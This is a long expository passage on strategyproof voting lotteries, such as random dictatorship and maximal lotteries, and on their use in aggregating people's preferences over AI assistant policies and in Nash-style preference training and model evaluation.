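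The easiest check is to ask random parts of the sample different versions of the question and publish all the results. If every version leads to roughly the same policy, the wording matters little. If the versions lead to (4, 0), (0, 4) and (7, 7), the developer learns that the votes haven't settled the matter and needs a way to choose among the versions. It could let everyone answer all of them and then pick the one that counts at random. No participant could gain by lying, because their answers don't affect the draw. Someone would still have to write the questions, but no writer could be sure of getting the result they wanted.

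## Random dictatorship and other strategyproof lotteries

Most of the rules so far avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by assuming that people have only certain kinds of preferences. The alternative is a lottery, in which people's ballots determine each option's probability and a random draw picks one. The simplest such rule, random dictatorship, draws one participant with fixed probabilities and adopts their favourite option. It gives nobody a reason to lie, whatever their preferences, but it can pick an option that nearly everyone dislikes.

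### Comparing two lotteries

A ranking doesn't always show which of two lotteries a person prefers. Suppose Ann ranks A first, C second and B last, and has to choose between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B. If A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0, the toss is worth 0.5 on average, so she should take it only if C is worth less than 0.5.

Other comparisons depend only on Ann's ranking. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another for her if it gives her at least as high a chance of her first choice, at least as high a chance of one of her top two, and so on down the ranking. For example, chances of 50%, 30% and 20% for her first, second and third choices dominate chances of 40%, 40% and 20%.

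Dominance is equivalent to having at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. If Ann's three options are worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, her expected utility is

u₃ + (u₂ − u₃) × (chance of a top-two option) + (u₁ − u₂) × (chance of her favourite).

Both differences are positive, so higher chances can only help her. Conversely, if one lottery gives her a lower chance of a top-two option than another, she will prefer the other when she values her top two at nearly 1 and her last choice at nearly 0.

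A rule that produces lotteries is strategyproof if the lottery from a person's honest ballot dominates every lottery they could get by lying. This definition, which Gibbard used in 1977, is strict because it counts a lie as manipulation if it would benefit the person under at least one utility function that fits their ranking, even if it would hurt them under others. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) points out that Gibbard's negative results depend on this definition.

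### Two rules that pass the test

Suppose random dictatorship draws Ann with probability w. Her ballot matters only if she is drawn, in which case she gets whatever she ranked first. A lie can therefore only move a probability of w from her favourite to an option she likes less. This never raises her chance of getting one of her top k options, for any k, so the lottery she gets by voting honestly dominates any she could get by lying.

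In Gibbard's second example, the organiser draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, using the rankings people have submitted. A lie can change the result only if the liar has ranked those two options in the wrong order, and then it can only help the one they like less. Tossing a coin to choose between this rule and random dictatorship would also be strategyproof.

### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

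Gibbard called these examples unattractive but proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into lotteries is much like them. Each is a random mixture of *unilateral* rules, which depend on one fixed person's ranking, and *duple* rules, which can only pick one of two fixed options.

In the proof, Ann swaps two neighbouring options, x and y, in her ranking. If the rule is strategyproof, the swap can only move probability from the option she moved down to the one she moved up. If the swap changed the chance of any other option, it would change her total chance of getting one of her top few options, and under some utility function she would gain from the swap or from undoing it.

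Suppose that Ben swaps a different pair of neighbouring options, w and z. At least one of x and y, say y, isn't in his pair, so his swap never changes y's probability. Ann's swap therefore adds the same amount to y's probability before and after Ben's. This means that other people's ballots can affect the amount only through how each of them ranks x against y. Gibbard shows that the amount is the sum of a part that depends only on Ann's ranking and a part that depends only on how everyone ranks x against y. The unilateral rules produce the first part and the duple rules produce the second.

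If there are three or more options, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof lottery that also satisfies unanimity. Suppose everyone submits the same ranking, with x first. A unanimous rule must pick x for certain, so every rule in the mixture must pick x. This excludes duple rules, since x could be an option outside the two that a duple rule can pick. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ranking, so it must pick that voter's top option whatever the others report, which makes that voter a dictator. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, each of n people must have the same chance, 1/n, of being the dictator.

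### Asking how strongly people feel

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, so a developer might ask for numerical ratings. These allow strategyproof lotteries that rankings don't. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) discusses the *quadratic lottery*, which uses only one randomly chosen voter's ratings. If three options are worth 1, v and 0 to that voter, it picks them with probabilities (4 − v²)/6, (1 + 2v)/6 and (1 − v)²/6.

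If the voter's true value for the second option is t and she reports v, her expected utility is (4 − v² + t + 2tv)/6, which is highest when v = t. A voter who values her second choice at 0.9 gets her favourite with probability 53% and her second choice with probability 47%. A voter who values it at 0 gets her favourite with probability 67% and each of the other two options with probability 17%.

The quadratic lottery violates unanimity, however, because even an option that everyone ranks first can lose. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof and unanimous lottery, even when people report utilities instead of rankings. Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen gave a new proof in 2007. A developer who insists on both strategyproofness and unanimity therefore gains nothing by asking people how strongly they feel.

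### The same ballots under two rules

Of 100 people, 40 rank the options A, C, B; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B. If everyone is equally likely to decide, random dictatorship gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25. In majority votes, C beats A 60 to 40 and B 65 to 35, and A beats B 65 to 35. A majority vote between two options chosen at random therefore picks C two times in three and A one time in three.

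The table gives each group's expected utility if first choices are worth 1, second choices 0.9 and last choices 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | The 40 (A, C, B) | The 35 (B, C, A) | The 25 (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| C for certain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

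All three groups do better with the random pair than with random dictatorship. The 35 people who want B gain the least, and they would prefer random dictatorship if their second choice were worth less than 0.84 to them.

But the pair rule breaks unanimity. If all 100 people ranked C first, the draw would still produce A and B one time in three, in which case C could not win. With ten options, a unanimous favourite would be in the drawn pair only one time in five. The developer of a shared AI would then usually adopt a policy that everyone likes less than another available one, which would be very hard to justify.

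*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) describes the two rules as opposite ends of the strategyproof range. In the problems it studies, mixing dictatorships works best for picking options that many people rank first, and majority votes on pairs work best for avoiding options that many people rank last. In the example, random dictatorship gives the average person their first choice 34.5% of the time and their last choice 37% of the time. For the pair rule, the figures are 30% and 12%.

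### No room for compromise

Everyone in the example would prefer C for certain to random dictatorship. The rule can't guarantee C because it ignores second choices. If all 100 people had different favourites and the same second choice, that second choice would have no chance of being selected.

Gibbard showed that every random dictatorship has this problem if at least two people have a chance of deciding: for some preferences, everyone would rather have something else than the draw. Suppose Ann decides with probability 0.3, and all the others want the option she likes least. If a compromise is worth 0.5 to her and 0.8 to each of them, they all prefer it to the draw, which is worth 0.3 to her and 0.7 to each of them.

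People could try to reach the compromise by misreporting together. In the example, suppose one A supporter and one B supporter agree to rank C first. Each loses 0.001 by moving one percentage point of probability from their favourite to C, but gains 0.009 from the other's vote also moving to C. As with vote trading, either could do better still by breaking the agreement.

Developers might accept a weaker guarantee to get a more decisive rule. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, asks which rules are strategyproof for people with particular utilities. With three options, one such rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each option a chance of one-third. People who value their second choice at exactly half have no reason to lie. People who value it at less than half may gain by creating a majority cycle,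 and people who value it at more may gain by breaking one. With four or more options, Lederer proves that no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner is strategyproof even for one utility function per ranking, if the same function applies to all rankings. (Maximal lotteries, which extend the Condorcet winner to profiles that have none, are therefore not strategyproof either.)

### How much welfare the draw can lose

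Researchers measure a rule's worst case by its *distortion*. They scale each person's utilities to add up to 1, then divide the total utility of the best option by the expected total utility of the rule's lottery. The distortion is the highest value this ratio can take with m options.

An example with 100 people and 100 options shows how badly random dictatorship can do. Ten people each have a different favourite, worth 0.5 to them, and all ten value the same compromise only slightly less. The other 90 are split into pairs, and each pair has a different favourite. Each of these 90 people assigns almost the same value, about 1/45, to their favourite and to each of 44 options that nobody ranks first. The compromise is worth about 5 in total.

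Under random dictatorship, each of the ten gets their favourite 1% of the time, which contributes 0.05 to total utility. Each of the 90 gets theirs 2% of the time, which contributes 0.04. The total is 0.09, about 1/56 of what the compromise would give. Picking an option uniformly at random would give a total of 1, because each person would get a hundredth of their total utility.

*Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, by Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, reports that the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to m^(3/2). The table compares this with the figures for other rules in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, by Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022).

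| Rule | Strategyproof | Order of the worst-case loss | Growth from 10 to 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic rule | no | m² | 100-fold |
| Random dictatorship | yes | m^(3/2) | 32-fold |
| An option picked blindly | yes | m | 10-fold |
| Harmonic lottery | yes | √(m log m) | 4.5-fold |
| Best lottery of any kind | no | √m | 3.2-fold |

Under the *harmonic lottery*, each person gives one point to their first choice, half a point to their second, a third of a point to their third, and so on. Each option's chance of winning is proportional to its total points. This is the same as drawing a person at random and then picking one of their options, with higher-ranked options more likely, so nobody gains by misreporting their ranking.

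No strategyproof lottery's distortion grows more slowly. In the example with 100 options, the harmonic lottery gives a total utility of at least 1.2, because it often picks one of the 44 options that 90 people like almost as much as their favourite. But it also breaks unanimity, since an option that everyone ranked first out of 100 would win only 19% of the time.

These worst cases are contrived. In simulations with 100 voters and 5 to 50 options, Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found that random dictatorship had smaller losses than four deterministic rules, including Borda, in almost every setting. The simulations still used the worst utilities that fit each set of rankings. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024) later found that with few options the exact worst-case losses are much smaller than the general formulas suggest, and that this can change which rule is best.

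Random dictatorship does much better if people's losses are distances in a shared space, with any number of dimensions. Let o be the option with the smallest total distance to everyone. By the triangle inequality, Ben's distance to Ann's favourite is at most his distance to o plus twice Ann's distance to o, because Ann is at least as close to her favourite as she is to o. Averaging over all choices of Ann and Ben shows that the expected loss is at most three times the smallest possible.

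No strategyproof lottery can guarantee a factor below three, according to *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019). Shah's *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* achieves that lower factor with a lottery that isn't strategyproof. So when preferences come from distances, requiring strategyproofness makes the worst case only a little worse. But Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023) warn in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* that it can be hard to tell in advance whether preferences have this structure.

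Random dictatorship is also vulnerable to careless answers, because it relies on a single ballot. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) assume that people make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this assumption, the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of options, while the distortion of Borda and Copeland doesn't depend on it.

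Suppose everyone values one option at 1 and 99 others at 0, and people choose the better option over any given alternative 73% of the time. Each person ranks it first only 2.7% of the time, so random dictatorship rarely picks it. Borda count uses all the comparisons, so it would easily identify the better option in a large population. This objection to random dictatorship is serious when choosing among many individual AI responses, but much less so when choosing among three or four clearly different policies.

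### Removing options before the draw

Random dictatorship gives even the most extreme participant some influence. If one person in a million wants an assistant that helps with any request, that policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen. How tolerable this is depends partly on whether the developer draws a participant once or for every query.

The simplest remedy is to remove dangerous options before anyone votes, which limits the worst-case loss. Random dictatorship is strategyproof for any list of options that doesn't depend on the ballots. But whoever draws up the list has a lot of power. In the example with 100 people, removing A raises C's chance from 25% to 65%, because the 40 people who wanted A now choose C. Removing B raises it to 60%.

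A developer might prefer to let the ballots decide which options to drop, for example any that fewer than 10% of people rank first. By Gibbard's theorem, this can't be strategyproof. Suppose 47 of 100 people rank A first, 44 rank B first and 9 rank C first, so the developer drops C and draws from the other 91 ballots. Ann, one of the 47, values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0. If she ranks A first, A wins with probability 47/91, so her expected value is 0.52. If she ranks C first instead, C stays on the list. A then wins with probability 0.46 and C with probability 0.10, which raises her expected value to 0.55.

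Lederer studies a milder version, in which an option wins for certain if all but k people rank it first, and random dictatorship decides otherwise. A voter can gain by lying only if an option is one vote short of winning for certain and they falsely rank it first.

Suppose k is 5. Of 100 people, 94 want the assistant to give drug doses with a warning, five want an assistant that helps with any request, and Ann wants doses without a warning. If Ann votes honestly, her favourite has a 1% chance of winning and the unrestricted assistant has a 5% chance. If she votes for doses with a warning, that option wins for certain. Assuming the unrestricted assistant is worth nothing to her, she gains by switching her vote if doses with a warning are worth more than a sixth as much to her as her favourite.

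With larger k, the guarantee covers almost nobody. If the developer wants to ignore up to 10,000 people in a million, it covers only people who value their second choice at less than about a ten-thousandth of their first. This still seems a reasonable compromise, because one person will rarely be able to tip the result, and anyone who does helps rule out a policy that almost nobody wants.

### Lotteries on a single line

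If preferences are single-peaked, the median rule is already strategyproof, so the developer doesn't need a lottery. Allowing lotteries still gives them more rules to choose from. Lars Ehlers, Hans Peters and Ton Storcken described all the unanimous and strategyproof lotteries for this case in 2002, and Chatterji, Roy and colleagues (2021) explain them in *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains*.

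For five people on the 0–10 medical scale, the designer of a rule that treats everyone alike fixes six lotteries over the scale. Each lottery gives the outcome when a certain number of people, from none to five, report 10 and the rest report 0. More reports of 10 must never make high settings less likely. To find the chance that the policy is at least 7, for example, the designer counts the people whose peaks are at 7 or above and uses the chance that the lottery for that number gives 7 or more. If each of the six lotteries puts all its probability on one setting, the rule is one of Moulin's medians with phantom voters. In random dictatorship, the lottery for k people gives 10 with probability k/5 and 0 otherwise.

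Peters and colleagues proved in 2014 that every such lottery is a random choice among deterministic strategyproof rules. So a developer can build any of them by drawing a rule and applying it. One useful example picks one of the three middle peaks at random. For a large population, the developer could draw a percentile between the 40th and the 60th and adopt the peak at that percentile. The most extreme participants could then never set the policy, whereas under random dictatorship they can.

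The table compares the rules for people with peaks at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9.

| Rule | Possible outcomes | Expected total loss, by distance | Expected total loss, by squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 13 | 51 |
| One of the middle three peaks | 3, 4 or 8 | 14.7 | 69.3 |
| Random dictatorship | 1, 3, 4, 8 or 9 | 16.8 | 92 |

By either measure, people lose more on average when the rule involves chance. But random dictatorship lets each side's influence grow gradually with its numbers. With peaks at 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9, one person changing sides moves the median from 1 to 9, but under random dictatorship it only raises the chance of 9 from 40% to 60%. The average outcome of random dictatorship is the mean of the peaks, and nobody gains by exaggerating. However, the policy chosen in this example is still either 1 or 9, never a compromise between them. If the aim is a compromise, the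 median with evenly spaced phantom voters seems a better choice.

The designer has less of the extra freedom when the line fits people's preferences less well. Chatterji and colleagues study *hybrid* preferences, which are single-peaked towards both ends of the scale but can take any form in the middle. Under these preferences, each person has a fixed weight, and every setting inside the middle stretch gets a probability equal to the total weight of the people who rank it first, as in random dictatorship. Each end of the scale also gets a probability equal to the total weight of the people whose favourites lie there, and the designer can choose only how to spread that probability within the end.

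Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, assume only that every possible profile has a Condorcet winner, not that the options lie on a line. With an odd number of people, the only strategyproof lotteries in which each option wins for certain under some profile are mixtures of dictatorships and the rule that picks the Condorcet winner. If the set of possible profiles is any larger and still suitably connected, only random dictatorships remain.

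## Maximal lotteries

Random dictatorship uses only people's first choices, so it can't pick a compromise. A *maximal lottery* instead uses every head-to-head majority vote. It is a lottery over the options, chosen so that no other option or lottery beats it in expected head-to-head votes. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in depth in 1984. A maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner for certain if there is one, and otherwise leaves the result to chance. It often gives everyone a better result than random dictatorship, but it isn't strategyproof.

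### A game played with majority margins

One option's *majority margin* over another is the number of people who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. Suppose 100 people rank three ways for an assistant to handle questions about drug doses. From best to worst, 40 people rank them refuse, warn, answer; 35 rank them warn, answer, refuse; and 25 rank them answer, refuse, warn. Each row of the table gives one option's margins over the others.

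| | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 30 | −20 |
| Warn | −30 | 0 | 50 |
| Answer | 20 | −50 | 0 |

The majority preferences here form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice. The player whose option wins the majority vote scores the margin, and the other player loses the same number of points. Always naming the same option is a mistake because the opponent can name one that beats it, so it is better to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. A lottery is maximal if a player who uses it does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

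In this example, the maximal lottery gives refusing a probability of 50%, warning 20% and answering 30%. Against an opponent who always picks refusing, it wins by a margin of 20 three times in ten and loses by a margin of 30 twice in ten, so it breaks even on average. It also breaks even against the other two options. When three options form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Warning gets the smallest probability, though 35 people rank it first, because the vote between refusing and answering is the closest.

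Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give a more intuitive reading. If an option drawn from the maximal lottery is compared with any given rival, a randomly chosen participant will prefer the drawn option at least half the time.

### Existence, calculation and duplicates

A maximal lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. In the game, one player can guarantee an average payoff of some amount v, and the opponent can keep them from averaging more. The game is the same for both players, so the opponent can guarantee v too. One player's gain is the other's loss, so v must be zero, which means some lottery never loses on average and is therefore maximal.

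To confirm that a lottery is maximal, we only need to compare it with each single option, because its result against a mixture is an average of those results. With m options, a maximal lottery is therefore a set of m probabilities that add up to 1 and satisfy m inequalities. Finding one is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even for many options. Ties can leave several maximal lotteries, but Brandl, Brandt and Seedig note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that there is almost always only one.

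If there is a Condorcet winner, any lottery that gives some probability to another option loses to the Condorcet winner on average. The maximal lottery therefore picks the Condorcet winner with certainty. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, it picks C, which all three groups preferred to random dictatorship.

Adding near-copies of an option doesn't help or hurt the other options. Suppose the developer offers a short and a long wording of the warning, and everyone ranks the two next to each other. Refusing still gets 50% and answering 30%. If the 35 people who rank warnings first prefer the long wording and the other 65 prefer the short one, the short wording gets all of the warning's 20%. Random dictatorship would give the long wording 35%, because only the people who rank warnings first would affect the choice of wording.

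Under Borda, which approximates RLHF, adding a near-copy of an option can change the winner. On these 100 rankings, warning wins with 110 points, to 105 for refusing and 85 for answering. If the developer adds a slightly worse version of refusing, which everybody ranks just below the original, refusing wins with 205 points to 145 for warning, but the maximal lottery doesn't change.

Brandl and his co-authors prove that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only lotteries that treat copies in this way and also meet a condition on merging groups. If two groups separately get the same lottery, the combined group must get it too. Maximal lotteries meet this condition because margins add up, so a lottery that never loses on average in either group can't lose in the two together. No deterministic rule has both properties. Without these properties, an organiser could influence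 the result by splitting up the population or padding the list of options.

The lottery also tends to give only a few options any chance of winning. In simulations with up to 30 options, cited by Brandl and colleagues, the average was fewer than four. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) reports that Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, if people's losses are distances in a shared space, the expected loss is at most three times the smallest possible. This is no worse than the bound for random dictatorship. They also proved that mixing maximal lotteries with certain other rules improves the guarantee.

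### Breaking a cycle and making one

Maximal lotteries are unanimous, so by Gibbard's theorem on lotteries they can't be strategyproof. Three people are enough to show how somebody gains.

Ann ranks the options a, b, c; Ben ranks them b, c, a; and Cara ranks them c, a, b. The majority preferences form a cycle with equal margins, so each option gets a probability of one-third. If Ann reports b, a, c instead, b beats each of the others by two votes to one and wins for certain. Let a be worth 1 to her, b worth v, and c worth 0. Her expected value is (1 + v)/3 if she reports honestly and v if she lies, so she gains by lying whenever v is more than one-half.

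Ann can also gain by creating a cycle. Suppose her true ranking is a, c, b, while Ben's and Cara's are as before. If she reports it honestly, c beats both other options and wins for certain. If she reports a, b, c instead, she recreates the cycle and each option gets a probability of one-third. She gains from this if c, now her second choice, is worth less than one-half to her.

With three people and three options, the maximal lottery is the same as the rule Lederer studied, which is strategyproof only for people who value their second choice at exactly one-half.

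In larger groups, the size of the margins makes it possible for someone to gain by lying, however much she values her second choice. Among the 100 people above, the chance of answering in full is proportional to the margin by which refusing beats warning. Somebody who ranks the options refuse, warn, answer can reduce that margin by reporting warn, refuse, answer. This makes answering in full, her last choice, less likely and the other two options more likely.

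| How many of the 40 swap their top two | Refuse | Warn | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 20.4% | 28.6% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 14 | 69.4% | 27.8% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

So people who want the assistant to refuse can make refusal more likely by claiming to prefer warnings. But the last row shows that if 16 people tell this lie, warning beats refusing and becomes the Condorcet winner, which leaves refusal with no chance of being chosen. A group would need good polling to know how many of its members should lie. In a population of a million, one person telling the same lie would raise the chance of refusal by only about one in a million.

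### What protection a Condorcet winner gives

Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, found conditions under which people can't gain by lying. He studied a version of the lottery that depends only on which option wins each majority vote, not on the margins. For the 100 people above, this version gives each option a one-third chance, and one person's lie changes the lottery only if it reverses a majority.

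Hoang also assumes that people compare lotteries in an unusual way. A person prefers one lottery to another if, by their own ranking, a draw from the first is more likely to be better than a draw from the second than to be worse. How much better or worse doesn't matter. For example, a person would be indifferent between getting their second choice for certain and having a one-third chance each of their favourite, second choice and last choice.

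With these preferences, nobody can gain by lying when the honest reports have a Condorcet winner. Suppose the winner is x and Ann lies. The resulting lottery is maximal for the reported rankings, so it is at least as likely to draw an option that now beats x as one that loses to x. Ann's lie can only reverse majorities she agreed with, so any option that now beats x is one she truly likes less than x. Every option she likes better than x still loses to it. The lottery is therefore at least as likely to give her something worse than x as something better.

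The argument still holds if everybody who shares Ann's ranking lies together. It also holds for a single liar when the lottery uses the margins, because a majority reversed by one ballot has the smallest possible margin. Hoang shows that no other rule based only on the winner of each majority vote has this property.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because most people care how much better one option is than another. When Ann created a cycle by reporting a, b, c, she was as likely to get something better than c as something worse. She gained nothing by Hoang's standard, but if c was worth 0.2 to her, her expected utility doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. Hoang points out that cautious people have less reason to gamble like this. But they also gain the most from breaking a cycle that arises from honest reports, since they would rather have their second choice for certain than a lottery.

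Even under Hoang's assumption, no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can stop people with different rankings from gaining by lying together. His proof uses seven ballots on four options, w, x, y and z. These ballots could result from lies told when x, y or z was the Condorcet winner. To remove any reason for those lies, the rule must give x, y and z a one-third chance each and w none. But the same ballots could also result from two people lying together when w was the Condorcet winner, where one prefers x and y to w and the other prefers x and z to w. Each then gets a two-thirds chance of an option they prefer to w.

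### Preferences on a line without an official line

Hoang's version gives better protection if people's true preferences are single-peaked or single-crossing. He proves that in any group that misreports together, at least one member then gains nothing by his standard. The median rule gives a stronger guarantee, but the organiser has to announce the line in advance and accept only ballots that fit it. Hoang thinks this is often unacceptable in politics, where people may reject the organiser's line. His rule accepts every ranking, and the organiser never has to announce a line.

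His example, in the terms used here, has 15 people. Seven rank refuse, warn, answer; three rank warn, refuse, answer; three rank warn, answer, refuse; and two rank answer, warn, refuse. Warning is the Condorcet winner, since it beats refusing by eight votes to seven and answering by thirteen to two. If the seven who want refusal falsely report refuse, answer, warn, then answering beats warning, while refusing still beats answering and warning still beats refusing.

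| Rule | Refuse | Warn | Answer | When the seven gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze method | 1 | 0 | 0 | always |
| Maximal lottery using margins | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.11 | if warning is worth less than 3/4 to them |
| Hoang's version | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | if warning is worth less than 1/2 to them |
| Median rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | never |

(The values assume that refusing is worth 1 to them and answering 0. The Schulze method is a deterministic rule that removes the narrowest majorities until some option is unbeaten.)

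The seven gain more from lying when the rule uses margins, because their lie creates a comfortable majority for answering over warning, while warning's majority over refusing stays at a single vote. If the organiser is confident about where the options belong on the line, the median rule is clearly better, because it gives the seven no reason to lie. Hoang's version is more attractive when people's views seem to fall along a line but nobody can say exactly where each option belongs.

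### The theorem that stops at the first cycle

The guarantee is stronger if cycles can't occur even after somebody lies, because the rule that picks the Condorcet winner is then strategyproof in Gibbard's strict sense. Brandt and colleagues showed that, with an odd number of people, the only other strategyproof rules are mixtures of this rule with dictatorships, and that only random dictatorships are strategyproof on any larger, suitably connected set of profiles.

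Their argument for the larger set starts with a profile that has no Condorcet winner and any option x in it. Some majority prefers another option, y, to x. If everyone in that majority moves y to the top of their ranking, y becomes the Condorcet winner. No voter has changed how x ranks against any other option, so under a strategyproof rule x's probability stays the same. But x isn't the Condorcet winner in the new profile, so all its probability there comes from the part of the rule that works like random dictatorship. This is true of every option in the original profile, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so the whole rule must be random dictatorship.

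A single extra profile can be enough. Brandt and colleagues give one that consists of Condorcet's three-person cycle and any number of pairs of people with opposite rankings, who cancel each other out. An even number of people complicates this slightly, because one person can turn a majority into a tie but can't reverse it. The same results hold if a fixed ranking breaks the ties.

This kind of strategyproofness covers only lies that lead to another profile with a Condorcet winner, but a person can also tell a lie that creates a cycle. With single-peaked preferences, the organiser can at least reject a ballot that doesn't fit the line. Here, a developer can't catch the lie by checking ballots one at a time, because Ann's report of a, b, c is an ordinary ranking and forms a cycle only in combination with Ben's and Cara's.

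The rule therefore needs a fallback for cycles, and every fallback has a drawback. If the fallback is a maximal lottery, people who don't much like the Condorcet winner may lie to create a cycle and get a lottery instead. The organiser could instead keep the old assistant whenever there is a cycle. If everybody likes the old assistant least, nobody gains by creating a cycle. But when the honest reports already form a cycle, everybody gets their least favourite option, so anyone who can break the cycle has a strong reason to lie. If some people like the old assistant, they can try to keep it by creating a cycle.

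Most real votes have a Condorcet winner, so I expect these problems to be rare in a large vote on a few policies. They are more serious when the vote is close, because small groups can then reverse a majority, or when people choose among very many options.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Some methods of training language models already approximate maximal lotteries. RLHF turns people's comparisons into one score for each response, so it cannot represent a cycle. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use these scores. The model plays against a rival model, and its payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to the rival's. Training looks for a model that does as well as possible against the strongest rival. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy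 alone.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution to this game is the maximal lottery over responses. The share of people who prefer one response to another is one-half plus half the majority margin (as a share of the population), and adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the best way to play. People who are indifferent should count as half a vote for each response, and they do if they choose at random when an annotation tool forces them to pick one. Halpern and colleagues note that several newer training methods are also designed to find this equilibrium.

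Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The task was to name a favourite colour from a list, and a simulated population supplied 2,048 comparisons between colours. The researchers trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a Nash-type method that draws several answers from the model and rewards each according to how often people prefer it to the others.

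| Simulated population | RLHF | Self-play method |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | red, almost always | blue, almost always |
| The same people without green | blue, almost always | blue, almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | one colour every time (green in this run) | each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory, but the task was very simple. It had only three possible answers, and the self-play method could look up the share of people who preferred each colour to another. Open-ended text is much harder because people compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Two earlier studies of Nash-type methods are somewhat closer to practice, since they trained a model to summarise text. In both, the model did better than RLHF, as judged by another language model rather than by people.

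The simulated people never lied, but the colour example also shows when Nash-type training removes the reason to lie. Three out of five people like blue best, so under this training the other two can't stop it from winning, and the three have no reason to misreport. Under Borda, the same three gained by ranking red below its true place in their preferences. Some people can still gain by lying under Nash-type training in the cyclic population, where anyone who values their second colour more than half as much as their favourite gains by ranking it first.

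It is unclear how often this would matter in training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that a Condorcet winner is unlikely among all possible responses to a prompt, but argue that there will still be a *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses in which each one beats every response outside the group by a majority. A maximal lottery uses only responses from this set, which is a sensible guarantee of quality. But if the set has more than one response, majority preferences within it may form a cycle, and people can then gain by lying about their preferences.

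### Robust lotteries

Researchers also use maximal lotteries to compare AI systems, with the systems as the options. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the maximal lottery, an equilibrium also called the von Neumann winner, because a population's preferences can be cyclic even when each individual's are not. Khalaf and his co-authors point out the weakness that the result can change sharply when the mix of people changes slightly.

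In their example, English and Spanish speakers compare three models. Among the English speakers, 80% prefer model 1 to each of the others, and 80% prefer model 2 to model 3. The Spanish speakers agree, except that 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1. If 51% of people are English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If 49% are, the majority preferences form a cycle and models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each, so a shift of two percentage points in the population moves about half of the probability.

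A *robust lottery* instead maximizes the result in the worst case over a range of possible populations. In this example, if the mix of speakers could be anything, it gives model 1 a probability of two-thirds and model 2 one-third. People in either group then prefer the lottery's choice to any single rival at least 40% of the time. Always choosing model 1 does worse, because only 20% of Spanish speakers prefer it to model 3.

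Khalaf and colleagues applied this to votes collected between April and July 2025 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They kept 37,109 votes on 23 models and grouped the votes by prompt language.

| Prompt language | Votes |
|---|---|
| English | 26,172 |
| Polish | 4,842 |
| Russian | 3,530 |
| Chinese | 2,565 |

With all the votes pooled, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery, which allowed for any mix of the four languages, spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery's worst-group result was better than the ordinary maximal lottery's, and its best-group results were slightly worse. The gap between its results on the original and held-back votes was about 2 percentage points, against 6 for the ordinary lottery. The pattern was similar on HUMAINE,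 another collection of votes, with annotators grouped by ethnicity.

The held-back votes are good evidence that the groups differ, but the details are less certain. Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the pairs of models on which the language groups disagreed most, with English speakers preferring Opus 4 and the others preferring Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study had only 54 direct comparisons of the two in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. Five votes can easily misrepresent a group's preference, so a different sample might have produced a somewhat different set of four models.

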